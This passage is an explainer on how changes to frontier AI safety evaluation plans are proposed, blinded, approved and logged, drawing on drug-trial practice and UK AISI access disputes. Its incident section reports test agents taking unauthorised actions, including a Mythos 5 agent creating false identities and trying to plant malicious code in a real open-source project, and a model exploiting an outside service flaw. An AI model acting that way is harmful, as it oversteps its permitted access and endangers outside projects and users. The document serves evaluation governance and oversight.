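The parties can allow a looser rule after a delay. If the change takes effect six months after they announce it, a developer can't use it to pass a model that is about to launch. Amodei writes that leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so few would hold back a finished model for six months to benefit from a weaker test. But a delay also prolongs the harm from a rule that everyone knows is wrong.

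Looser rules can instead apply only to future models. This prevents anyone from fitting the rule to a known score, provided "future" is defined carefully. A developer may already have tested early checkpoints of its next model and know that it will fail. It is safer to include only models whose training has not started when the rule changes, because nobody can have seen their scores.

Requiring an outside reviewer's consent is more flexible than allowing only stricter changes, because the reviewer can approve a harmless correction in a day. The value of this consent depends on how independent the reviewer is and what they know about the results.

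Public explanation is the weakest option, though it takes little effort. Anthropic says in its policy that it will try not to lower its roadmap goals simply because it can't meet them. Its archive, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, preserves the original wording of goals that the company has completed or meaningfully modified. One goal was to find ways around its safeguards better than outside bug hunters do. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic reported completing the goal on 6 October 2026. Readers can check such claims against the original wording, but they can't stop Anthropic from lowering a goal.

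For the invented plan, a combination would work better than any single rule.

| Change | Rule |
|---|---|
| Adds a test or lowers a limit | Applies at once to models that have no score yet; an added test lapses after 12 months unless the parties renew it |
| Drops a test or raises a limit | Needs outside consent and applies only to models whose training starts after publication |
| Has an unclear direction | Counts as looser unless a bridging study shows otherwise |
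| Corrects a mistake that anyone can verify without seeing scores | Needs outside consent but can apply to the current model |
| Raises the 5% cap on false clearance | Not allowed during the life of the plan |

The third row covers harness changes outside the pre-authorised scope. The parties can use adaptations already in the plan, such as the rule for replacing a saturated benchmark, without treating them as a loosening.

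Added tests expire after 12 months so that they don't pile up. The parties should decide on each renewal before the next model takes the test, so that its scores don't influence the decision. Original tests don't expire, so a developer can't wait for the core of the plan to lapse.

The first row applies only to models without a score because people can also rationalise a stricter change after seeing a result. An outside tester who wants to stop a release could lower the limit from 30 to 25 after a model has scored 28. That wouldn't increase false clearance, but it would make the agreed limit meaningless to the developer, which would then have little reason to sign another plan. If the tester has found a real hazard, the emergency rules already allow a temporary block while the other parties review the evidence.

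## Deciding who approves a change and what they may know

Many rules for changing an evaluation plan require consent from someone outside the company that built the model. That consent is worth little if the person giving it knows the change would turn a failure into a pass. Drug trials reduce this problem by keeping interim results from the people who can change the plan.

### Who sees the results of a drug trial

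As in RECOVERY, the results of interim looks normally go to an independent data monitoring committee, not to the sponsor. A separate group of statisticians, preferably from outside the sponsor, prepares the committee's figures and does no other work on the trial. The committee sends its recommendations to sponsor staff who don't run the trial. They can usually act on advice such as "continue" without seeing the data behind it. If the committee recommends stopping early, it may show those staff the main results so they can decide whether to stop.

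ICH explains in E20 that people who know how a treatment is doing may change their behaviour in ways that are "difficult to predict and impossible to adjust for". Doctors who hear that a drug looks weak may enrol fewer patients, and patients may stop taking it. The trial could then fail even if the drug works. ICH therefore recommends withholding each group's results even when doctors and patients know who is getting which treatment.

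A change to the trial can itself reveal the results. Suppose a company resets the size of its trial from the interim effect, using a standard formula:

patients per group = 21 / *d*²

Here *d* is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, and the constant 21 gives a 90% chance of detecting that difference in a two-sided test at the 5% level. The company planned for a difference of 0.4, which needs 132 patients per group. If it then announces a new target of 234 per group, anyone who knows the formula can work out that the interim difference was 0.30.

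ICH suggests coarser rules, under which many interim results lead to the same change. For example, the plan could allow only one larger sample size, 240, for any interim difference between 0.2 and 0.35. The company can also keep the details from the trial team by putting them in a confidential appendix to the committee's charter, and tell hospitals only that recruitment is continuing.

The halfway look in the invented plan of 200 break-in tasks has the same weakness. The run ends there if the model has solved nine or fewer tasks, or 21 or more, so a developer that hears the run is continuing knows the score is between 10 and 20. Testers can keep the time of the look secret, but a developer that hosts the model can work it out by counting the attempts.

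The separation failed in a trial testing whether Contrave, a weight-loss drug, caused heart attacks, strokes or deaths from heart disease. In March 2015 its maker, Orexigen, published interim results in connection with a patent, when the trial had recorded a quarter of the planned events. At that point, 59 patients on placebo and 35 on the drug had suffered an event. By the halfway point the totals were 102 and 90, so between the two counts patients on the drug had suffered more events, 55 against 43. The trial's investigators reported these figures in the medical journal JAMA in 2016. The trial's academic leaders recommended ending it because of the disclosure, and the drug's effect on the heart remained uncertain.

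Regulators can put pressure on the separation too, as Britain's did during RECOVERY's test of hydroxychloroquine.

In a clinical trial, the sponsor can amend the protocol but doesn't know the results. The committee that sees the results can only make recommendations. AI developers can often see the scores and change the test.

### How developers and testing institutes work together

Britain's AISI has no legal power to demand a model, and developers share models with it voluntarily. Narayan (2025), Britain's AI minister, wrote in a parliamentary answer that it had tested more than 30. Narayan told the Business and Trade Committee in July 2026 that this access came from "capability, not statute" (*Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). According to Narayan, no country outside the United States gets early access by law, and only Britain and the United States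 test closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) chooses which risks to test. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, it said that defining in advance which results would count as above a threshold was a long-term goal. It publishes some results itself, and developers report others in their system cards.

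Testing time is often short. AISI's post describes three tiers of testing. A light, automated test takes one to two weeks including the report, a standard test takes one to two weeks, and the most thorough takes several. At the July hearing, Charlie Maynard, an MP, complained that AISI's results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were only interim and came from a "compressed testing window". Maynard also said AISI had been unable to verify whether the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was effective. Narayan disputed that AISI had been unable to evaluate the models and offered the committee more detail.

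The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release. The US government can also influence who else gets access. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading developers to withhold new models from Britain's AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) recount in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. According to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the reason was to make sure that US systems were secure before partners received the models. AISI regained access after 17 days, but a gap that long would take up most of a three-week test.

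Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research work with each developer on agreed terms, which can include limits on publication. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the text because METR had received sensitive information. METR added that this was not true of its other published reports. An evaluator that needs a developer's permission to publish may be unable to tell outsiders that the developer changed the test.

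Neither the institutes nor the developers appear to have published their rules for changing an agreed test, so outsiders can't tell who may ask for a change, whether the people who approve it know the model's score, or how often testers refuse requests. They also can't tell whether the shortened tests that Maynard described followed a plan or replaced one. Parliament has had trouble getting answers too. In a September 2026 letter, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained that the committee's request to meet AISI had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

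### Britain's debate over a legal right to test

In July 2025 the British government still planned to legislate. Asked about mandatory testing, Clark (2025), then a technology minister, promised an AI bill. A year later Narayan told the committee that a legal footing might help at some point but that the voluntary system was working.

Critics wanted a power to stop releases as well as a right to test. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a House of Lords exchange in which a peer said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards on Fable 5 and Mythos before launch and that Anthropic had released the model regardless. The peer asked for AISI to be able to delay or prevent dangerous launches. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's rules, including the lack of statutory access to models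 and of any power to halt a release. It pointed out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about safety.

The government has since moved further from legislation. On 6 December the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, called mandatory independent checks before release "counter-productive", according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026). He argued that Britain depends on American models and shouldn't make them harder to get.

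The events of September support both sides. AISI lost access because of a request from Washington, which shows how fragile goodwill is. But a British law could not have overruled the White House. It could only have kept untested models off the British market, which is the outcome Reynolds wants to avoid. Even with a right of access, the parties would still need to settle in the plan who may change a test once it has begun.

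### A joint process

The process below gives the decision to people who don't know the model's score. Its details are illustrative.

1. The developer, the institute or any member of the testing team may request a change. The request goes to the test coordinator, who does not see scores.
2. The request gives the old and new wording, the evidence for the change, the date somebody first noticed the problem, and the tasks affected. It states whether the change is likely to raise or lower scores and which scores the requester has seen. It must not reveal any result of the model under test.
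3. The coordinator assigns the change to a class, and any party can move it to a higher one.
4. Two reviewers assess each substantial change. One works for the institute but not on this test. The other is an outside expert whom the developer and the institute chose together before testing began. They may see server logs and reference models' results, but not the new model's scores or transcripts.
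5. If the reviewers disagree, a third expert named in the plan decides within two working days. When testers can run both versions, they may do so while they wait, and the higher score counts unless the expert finds that version invalid.

| Class of change | Who decides | Time limit | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Coordinator | Same day | The old wording stays |
| Notifiable | The party making the change | Tells the others within five working days | The change stands |
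| Substantial, before the scored run | Two reviewers | Five working days | Deputies get another five; the old plan stays |
| Substantial, once the scored run has begun | Two reviewers | Two working days | Deputies get another two; nobody may clear the model |
| Urgent | Anyone running the test, the developer or the institute | Acts at once, tells the others within a day and applies for any lasting change within seven days | The run stays stopped |

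Reviewers should ask whether they would accept the change if it moved the score in the opposite direction. Someone who knows the score will find it hard to answer honestly. Suppose someone asks to rerun 24 of the 200 tasks because of a fault that in fact had no effect on the results. If reviewers who know the score allow the rerun only when the model has failed, a model with a true success rate of 20% will be cleared about 6.1% of the time instead of 4.3%. If they decide without knowing the score, it will still be cleared 4.3% of the time.

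A request can reveal the score even if it contains no numbers, much as the new trial size revealed the drug's effect. If developers request a change after 60% of failed tests but only 10% of passed ones, and half of all models fail, a reviewer who receives a request can infer an 86% chance that the model failed. Routine checks reduce this problem. If an engineer who hasn't seen the scores inspects every network after every run, a reviewer can't infer how the model did from that engineer's request.

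Everyone involved needs the power to stop a run, because outside testers can cause harm too. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs between 25 and 28 July. In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 created false identities and tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. AISI had allowed internet access and turned off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full ability. It found no resulting harm outside the test. Separately, a configuration error in a test by Irregular let a Meta model exploit a flaw in an outside service.

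A developer must be able to stop an institute's run, most simply by cutting off access to the model. The reviewers must read an account of the incident before they approve a restart. If the account reveals the model's score, their deputies should handle any later requests about scoring.

### One request in a three-week window

In the invented plan, testers have 15 working days and spend the first ten tuning prompts on practice tasks. The scored run starts on the evening of the tenth day, a Friday. At midnight a digital certificate expires on 24 of the simulated networks, and one of the model's tools can no longer connect to them. The tasks are harder but still possible, and no server has failed, so the plan's rules for faulty tasks and interrupted attempts don't apply.

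If nobody noticed, the fault could lead to a false clearance. If a model with a true success rate of 20% solved only 5% of the tasks on the affected networks, its chance of clearance would rise from 4.3% to about 14%.

| Working day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The developer provides the model. All parties state which scores they have already seen. |
| 5 | Last day for a substantial request that reviewers with five working days can decide before the scored run. |
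| 10 | Tuning ends. The scored run starts in the evening and the certificate expires at midnight. |
| 11 | In a routine check, an engineer finds failed connections on 24 networks and none on the other 176. The engineer asks to renew the certificate and rerun those 24 tasks. The coordinator classes the change as substantial. Reference models attempt the 24 tasks overnight, with the old certificate and a new one. |
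| 12 | The reviewers read the logs and the reference results. One asks whether the new certificate changes anything else. |
| 13 | The engineer answers and the reviewers approve. Testers rerun all 24 tasks overnight, including any the model had solved. |
| 14 | The grader scores the new attempts, which replace the old ones. Testers read the transcripts. |
| 15 | The parties see the final score and apply the limit of 30. |

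This schedule has no slack. With the ordinary limit of five working days, the reviewers could take until day 16, and the final score would arrive on day 18. If they missed the two-day limit and their deputies took two more days, it would arrive on day 17. A request on day 14, after somebody noticed the failed connections in a transcript, would delay the score until day 18 even if the reviewers met the two-day limit.

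Delay does the most harm in the third week, when the developer may already have announced a release date. The plan should extend the window by one day for each day a request takes beyond it, so that there is time for both a proper review and a result. Inspecting every network before the scored run would be even less disruptive. A check on day 9 for certificates about to expire would have made the request unnecessary.

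### Objections to the process

Developers usually see the results first. They can run similar tests themselves, and if they host the model they may be able to read every attempt. Keeping the scored tasks with another party can delay this, but not for long, so the plan withholds the scores from the reviewers instead. ICH accepts a similar compromise when a sponsor has a compelling reason to see interim results, provided that few people see them, those people don't run the trial, and somebody records who saw what. A developer could still report only the faults that lower its model's score. Routine checks catch some of the others, but not those that nobody thought to look for.

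An institute that depends on voluntary access may approve changes to keep a developer friendly. It may also lose access halfway through a test, as AISI could have in September. The process lowers the stakes by letting reviewers decide only whether a changed test can count towards clearance. A developer can release the model without clearance if it says so. Naming the outside expert in advance also helps, because that person can continue if the institute has to withdraw. A developer that doesn't care about clearance can still ignore the plan, and only a law could change that.

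Few people understand both the tests and the statistics, and many of them work for developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that AISI must not overstretch its technical staff. The reviews need not take long. If an institute tested 20 models a year, each test produced three substantial change requests, and two reviewers spent half a day on each request, the reviews would take 60 working days, or about a quarter of one person's year. Having reviewers available within two days is harder, so several institutes and developers could share a pool of them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that Britain's national accreditation service could certify testing firms, which would make it easier to find qualified people.

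A reviewer with a veto can also block an update that the test needs. A reviewer who is unsure about a new prompting method may refuse it because refusing feels safer, even though the old method may understate what the model can do. Reviewers who refuse a change should therefore state what evidence would change their minds. Evaluators can also limit a reviewer's power to block better elicitation by running both versions and counting the higher score. This doesn't help when a fault has inflated the score, because counting the higher score would preserve the error. In that case the third expert has to decide.

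### Developer, institute or third party

The parties could use a simpler process and give all approvals to one body.

| Approver | Advantages | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | Can decide in hours and knows the model and its own software best | Wants to release the model and usually knows its score |
| Institute alone | Answers to a government and can use classified knowledge of threats | Needs the developer's goodwill, may lose access for political reasons, and may already know the score from running the test |
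| Third party alone | Can stay away from the scores and work with several developers | May depend on developers for income or access, and does not answer to the public |

The developer alone can approve minor changes, such as correcting a misspelt task title, but developer-only approval offers no protection against post hoc rationalisation when a change could affect the decision. An institute is better placed to judge a new threat, especially when the evidence is secret, but it should keep its reviewers separate from its testing team. A third party is better suited to reviewing a technical repair, such as replacing the expired certificate, because the reviewer needs only the logs and some knowledge of the software.

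The joint process costs more than any of these and requires an institute with access to the model. If the institute loses access, the plan should provide for a second outside expert to replace the institute's reviewer. Otherwise, a government could block every change, and any clearance that depended on one, by telling a developer not to share its model with the institute.

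## Recording changes and checking them afterwards

Unless someone keeps a record at the time, outsiders have to trust the parties' claim that reviewers approved a change without knowing the model's score. A good record also lets a later reader undo the change and see what conclusion the original plan would have led to.

### What to write down

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a protocol in which teams register their goals, design and plan before they test an AI system. A team may depart from its plan if it documents and justifies each departure.

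The illustrative entry below records the harness change in the invented plan of 200 break-in tasks. The model solved 28 tasks with the old harness and 38 with the new one.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and class | Change 7, substantial |
| Old text | The harness cuts off command outputs after 200 lines |
| New text | The harness shows command outputs in full |
| Reason and evidence | A real attacker would see everything. In six practice transcripts from day 8, the model missed a password below the cut |
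| Proposer | An engineer at the institute, day 12, 09:30 |
| Approvers | Two named reviewers, day 13, 16:00 |
| Results each person had seen | Engineer: practice transcripts. Reviewers: server logs and reference models' scores. Institute's test lead: the score of 28, opened on day 11 at 10:05. Developer: none, by its own account |
| Expected effect | Higher scores |
| Actual effect, added on day 15 | 28 before, 38 after |

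The results each person had seen are the hardest part to reconstruct later, as Coskinas and colleagues found when auditing Australian trials. Where possible, the entry should rely on the server's log of who opened the score file, since people forget what they saw and when. The coordinator should also record rejected requests, because a reviewer may want to compare them with approved ones.

Even published research often omits test dates. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited papers that test language models and found that only 18.4% of those with full text stated when the researchers had run the tests.

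### Version numbers and hashes

Readers can use a version number to identify which plan produced a score. The parties could call the signed plan version 1.0. Correcting a typing error would make it 1.0.1, and a change that passes a bridging study would make it 1.1. A change that leaves old and new scores no longer comparable, such as this harness change, would make it 2.0.

The parties can use a cryptographic hash to detect unannounced edits. SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters, and even the smallest change to the file produces a very different string. For example, changing "hello" to "Hello" changes the start of the hash from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3.

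In an append-only log, people may add entries but not alter or delete old ones. Each entry includes the hash of the one before it. If somebody changes the clearance limit in entry 3 from 30 to 33, that entry's hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 4. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so the coordinator should send the newest hash to all parties after each entry. The hashes in a rewritten log would then not match the ones they received.

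A matching hash proves only that a text has not changed since somebody else received the hash. The text may still be false or incomplete, and its author may have known the results when writing it. Somebody could also lodge the hashes of ten plans and reveal only one that the model passed, which raises the risk of false clearance just as trying ten prompts does. The parties should therefore number every plan they lodge and account for all of them.

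### A locked specification

Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, used hashes to lock a whole test. Zhang gave three AI models everyday observations from worlds with unfamiliar physics and asked them to work out the laws, make predictions and review their own work. Before collecting results, Zhang put the prompts, pass criteria and scoring scripts for each world in a file, wrote the file's SHA-256 hash at the top, and tagged that version in git, which stores successive versions of files. Whenever anyone tries to save a change to the project, an automatic check recalculates the hash and blocks the change if it doesn't match the recorded one.

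Zhang's rule is never to edit a registered file. If a criterion proves faulty, Zhang issues a new version with its own hash and flags the change in any results that depend on it.

Each of the three models made five attempts in each world. Together they passed 6 of 15 attempts in a world where force equals mass times velocity, 6 of 15 in Aristotle's physics, and none of 15 in a world where every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% a second. A score of zero might tempt a researcher to relax a criterion, and the lock lets readers check whether that happened.

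Someone can edit the file and still pass the automatic check by updating the hash at the top. The tagged version would expose the edit, unless the owner had also rewritten the project's history. A copy of the original hash held by an outsider would expose it even then.

### A result that vanished

*Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (Otterson, 2026) compared AI models at writing software tests that catch deliberately planted bugs. The study needed ten numbered amendments to its registered plan and one change to a prompt template. Otterson's software would not start a run unless the protocol exactly matched the saved version, and Otterson logged every departure in an append-only file.

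In the first analysis, the set-up with an OpenAI model caught 217 bugs that the one with an Anthropic model missed, and missed none that the other caught (*p* = 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶). But the harness had cut off the Anthropic model's replies at 16,000 tokens and given the cut-off replies no credit. After Otterson fixed this and reran the affected tests, the OpenAI set-up caught only five bugs that the other missed, and still missed none that the other caught. That difference was not significant at the registered 5% level (*p* = 0.0625).

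Only part of that collapse came from better measurement. Of the 217 bugs, 185 were in a program that dropped out of the comparison because it never produced a valid rerun. Before the last attempt, Otterson wrote down that another failure would count as missing data, so readers can see that the exclusion followed a rule. Otterson reports both the original and the corrected result.

### Five models or six

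*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether AI models withhold medical information that people need. Six models answered questions based on 60 scenarios, ten times each. One of the six, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored a selection of the answers, including some of its own, from 0 to 4 for the harm done by what they left out. The first registered hypothesis was that every model's median score would be above 0.5.

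| | Registered analysis | Analysis behind the headline |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as one result | A model's average for a scenario | A single answer |
| Blank answers | Left out | Scored 4, the worst score |
| Models that passed the statistical test | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| *p*-value for GPT-5.2 | 0.08 | 0.00003 |

In the summary of results, Gringras describes the hypothesis as supported and gives the five-of-six result in a footnote. An appendix lists the registered tests alongside the tests Gringras ran.

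GPT-5.2's average score was 1.13 with the blank answers and 0.64 without them, so its result depended heavily on how the analysis treated them. Giving blank answers the worst score is defensible because they leave a patient with no help. But 85 of GPT-5.2's 86 blank answers in the main run had used up the 2,048-token limit, so they may reflect the test set-up more than a refusal to give information. When including and excluding blank answers are both reasonable, readers need to know which the researcher chose before seeing the data.

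Even the five-of-six result only partly follows the plan, because it appears to use the same 785 scores, 540 of which came from a pilot run that the registration had excluded.

Gringras also skipped a registered check that compared the AI scorer with physicians. On the seven answers both scored, the AI scorer averaged 1.43 and the two physicians 0.14 and 0.00. The physicians used a different scoring guide, so the gap doesn't prove the AI scorer was wrong, but it suggests the check mattered. People who log only their changes can easily leave out a step they never took, so a reviewer should also go through the original plan line by line.

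### Registering before the model is available

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* used two tasks with known answers. One had 100 peer reviews from 2020, assumed to be human-written. The other had 100 pairs of food diaries, in which the second day was lower in calories about half the time. A configuration counted as giving a false finding if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

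Across the two tasks, seven configurations gave false findings on GPT 5.4, the last model released before the registration. Only one of the seven did so again on Grok 4.20, the first eligible model released afterwards. Over the whole study, about 73% of false findings did not recur on the next model.

This study also departed slightly from its registration by adding GPT 5.4 to the pilot models. If the comparison starts from GPT 5.3, the next most recent model, the published table contains five false findings, none of which recurred on Grok 4.20. Including GPT 5.4 therefore made the method look slightly worse.

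### Checking the harness change

A reviewer should start by rerunning the original plan and reporting both results. In the running example, the old harness gives 28 successes, which is within the limit of 30 for clearance, while the new one gives 38, which exceeds it. Few published results include enough detail for a rerun. *Evaluation Cards* found that 96.5% of the results it examined lacked at least one of the basic settings needed.

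The reviewer then compares the time of the change with when people saw results. The engineer asked for the new harness almost a day after the test lead opened the score. The test lead may have said nothing, but the reviewer can't be sure that the request was independent of the result. The reviewer should also ask why the engineer waited until day 12 to act on transcripts from day 8.

Counting the changes that favoured the developer can reveal a pattern that no single change would. Suppose nine changes over two years affected scores, and eight of them helped the developer. If each had been equally likely to help or hurt, the chance of eight or more helping would be about 2%. That is a reason to look closer but not proof of bias, because the expected split depends on the kinds of change. Better elicitation usually raises scores, for example, while closing a leak usually lowers them. A count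 also gives a trivial change the same weight as a decisive one.

The reviewer should count separately for each conclusion, because one change can weaken one conclusion and strengthen another. Otterson's repair removed the striking difference between the two companies' models, but it strengthened the finding that repeated rounds of test-writing beat a single attempt. Repeated rounds led by 79 bugs to 5 before the repair and by 105 to 0 after it.

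Finally, the reviewer asks, as the approvers should have done, whether the reason would still hold if the result had been the opposite. The engineer argued that a real attacker would see the full output, which would be just as good a reason if the score had fallen to 18. "The new score fits better with the model's other results" would not pass this test. The engineer's reason would look less convincing if earlier log entries showed that the engineer had noticed the same fault while testing a model that had already failed, and left it alone.

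Based on the record, the change should stand. The plan counts the higher of two valid scores, so the model doesn't get clearance. The reviewer should publish the doubt about timing alongside that decision.

### Two reports of the same test

An honest report could read:

> With the harness in plan 1.0, which cut off long command outputs, the model solved 28 of 200 tasks. That score would have cleared it. With the harness in plan 2.0, which shows the outputs in full, the model solved 38. It solved 14 tasks it had failed before and failed four it had solved. An engineer proposed the change after the first score was available, but says they had not seen that score. Both runs were valid, so the higher score counts and we have not cleared the model.

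A report that hides the first result could read:

> The model solved 38 of 200 tasks, above the limit of 30. We have not cleared it.

The second report is accurate and gives the same decision. But if the previous model had solved 26 tasks with the old harness, readers would see a rise of 12 tasks, when the like-for-like rise was two. They also couldn't ask whether a tester had picked the new harness to block the release. If somebody later found that the new harness exposed the hidden text, readers wouldn't know that an earlier score existed. A developer could use the same short format to publish only the score of 28 and announce that the model had passed.

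*Evaluation Cards* has a field for a link to the registered plan, but the field was empty for all 635 benchmarks. Some may have plans registered elsewhere, but readers can't get to those plans from the score. The link matters because the format relies on outside registries to record commitments made before a run and changes made during it.

### What a record can miss

The log does not include private runs made before it began. A developer that holds the tasks could secretly try several versions of a plan and propose the one its model passes. Carro and colleagues complain that recent system cards from the largest developers contain very little information about whether a model took other tests that went unreported.

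Registering a plan before a model's release protects against this only if the people who register it have no early access to the model. Grok 4.20 came out six days after the researchers registered their protocol, so its developer, xAI, almost certainly had a working version when they registered it. If a developer helps write the plan, the parties should sign it before training starts, or another party should hold the tasks.

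Public registries offer some protection against people who register many plans and reveal only one. AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate plans, and the Open Science Framework makes registrations public after a waiting period.

Some entries are too dangerous to publish, such as one explaining which tool made a model better at breaking into networks. The coordinator can instead publish the class of the change, its effect on the score and a hash of the full entry, and give the text to the reviewers. Short entries need random characters added before hashing. Otherwise, if an entry gave only a limit from 0 to 200, anyone could hash every possible value and find the one that matches. Outsiders can later confirm that the entry didn't change, but they have to trust the reviewers' judgement of the reason for the change.

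A complete log can also be too long for anyone to read. Otterson's harness had recorded the cut-off replies as rejected, with notes that pointed to other causes. The automatic checks missed the fault, but a sceptical reviewer found it by asking why those replies had failed.

*Evaluation Cards* offers a plain-language summary for officials and a detailed view of the same records for researchers. An evaluation report could similarly list on its first page every change that affected a score or a decision, with the results before and after. Reviewers could check a random sample of the minor changes. If three of 60 entries classed as minor should have been classed higher, a reviewer who read 20 of the 60 would have a 71% chance of finding at least one of the three.

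AI models could read the rest, preferably models other than the one that did the work. In Zhang's study, the model reviewed its own work and reported no errors in at least two-thirds of the trials that contained an earlier error. For Otterson's manuscript, a review using a different AI model found a serious design flaw. The set-ups being compared had started from different initial tests, so luck in those tests could have affected the results. Otterson ran a second experiment to remove the problem.
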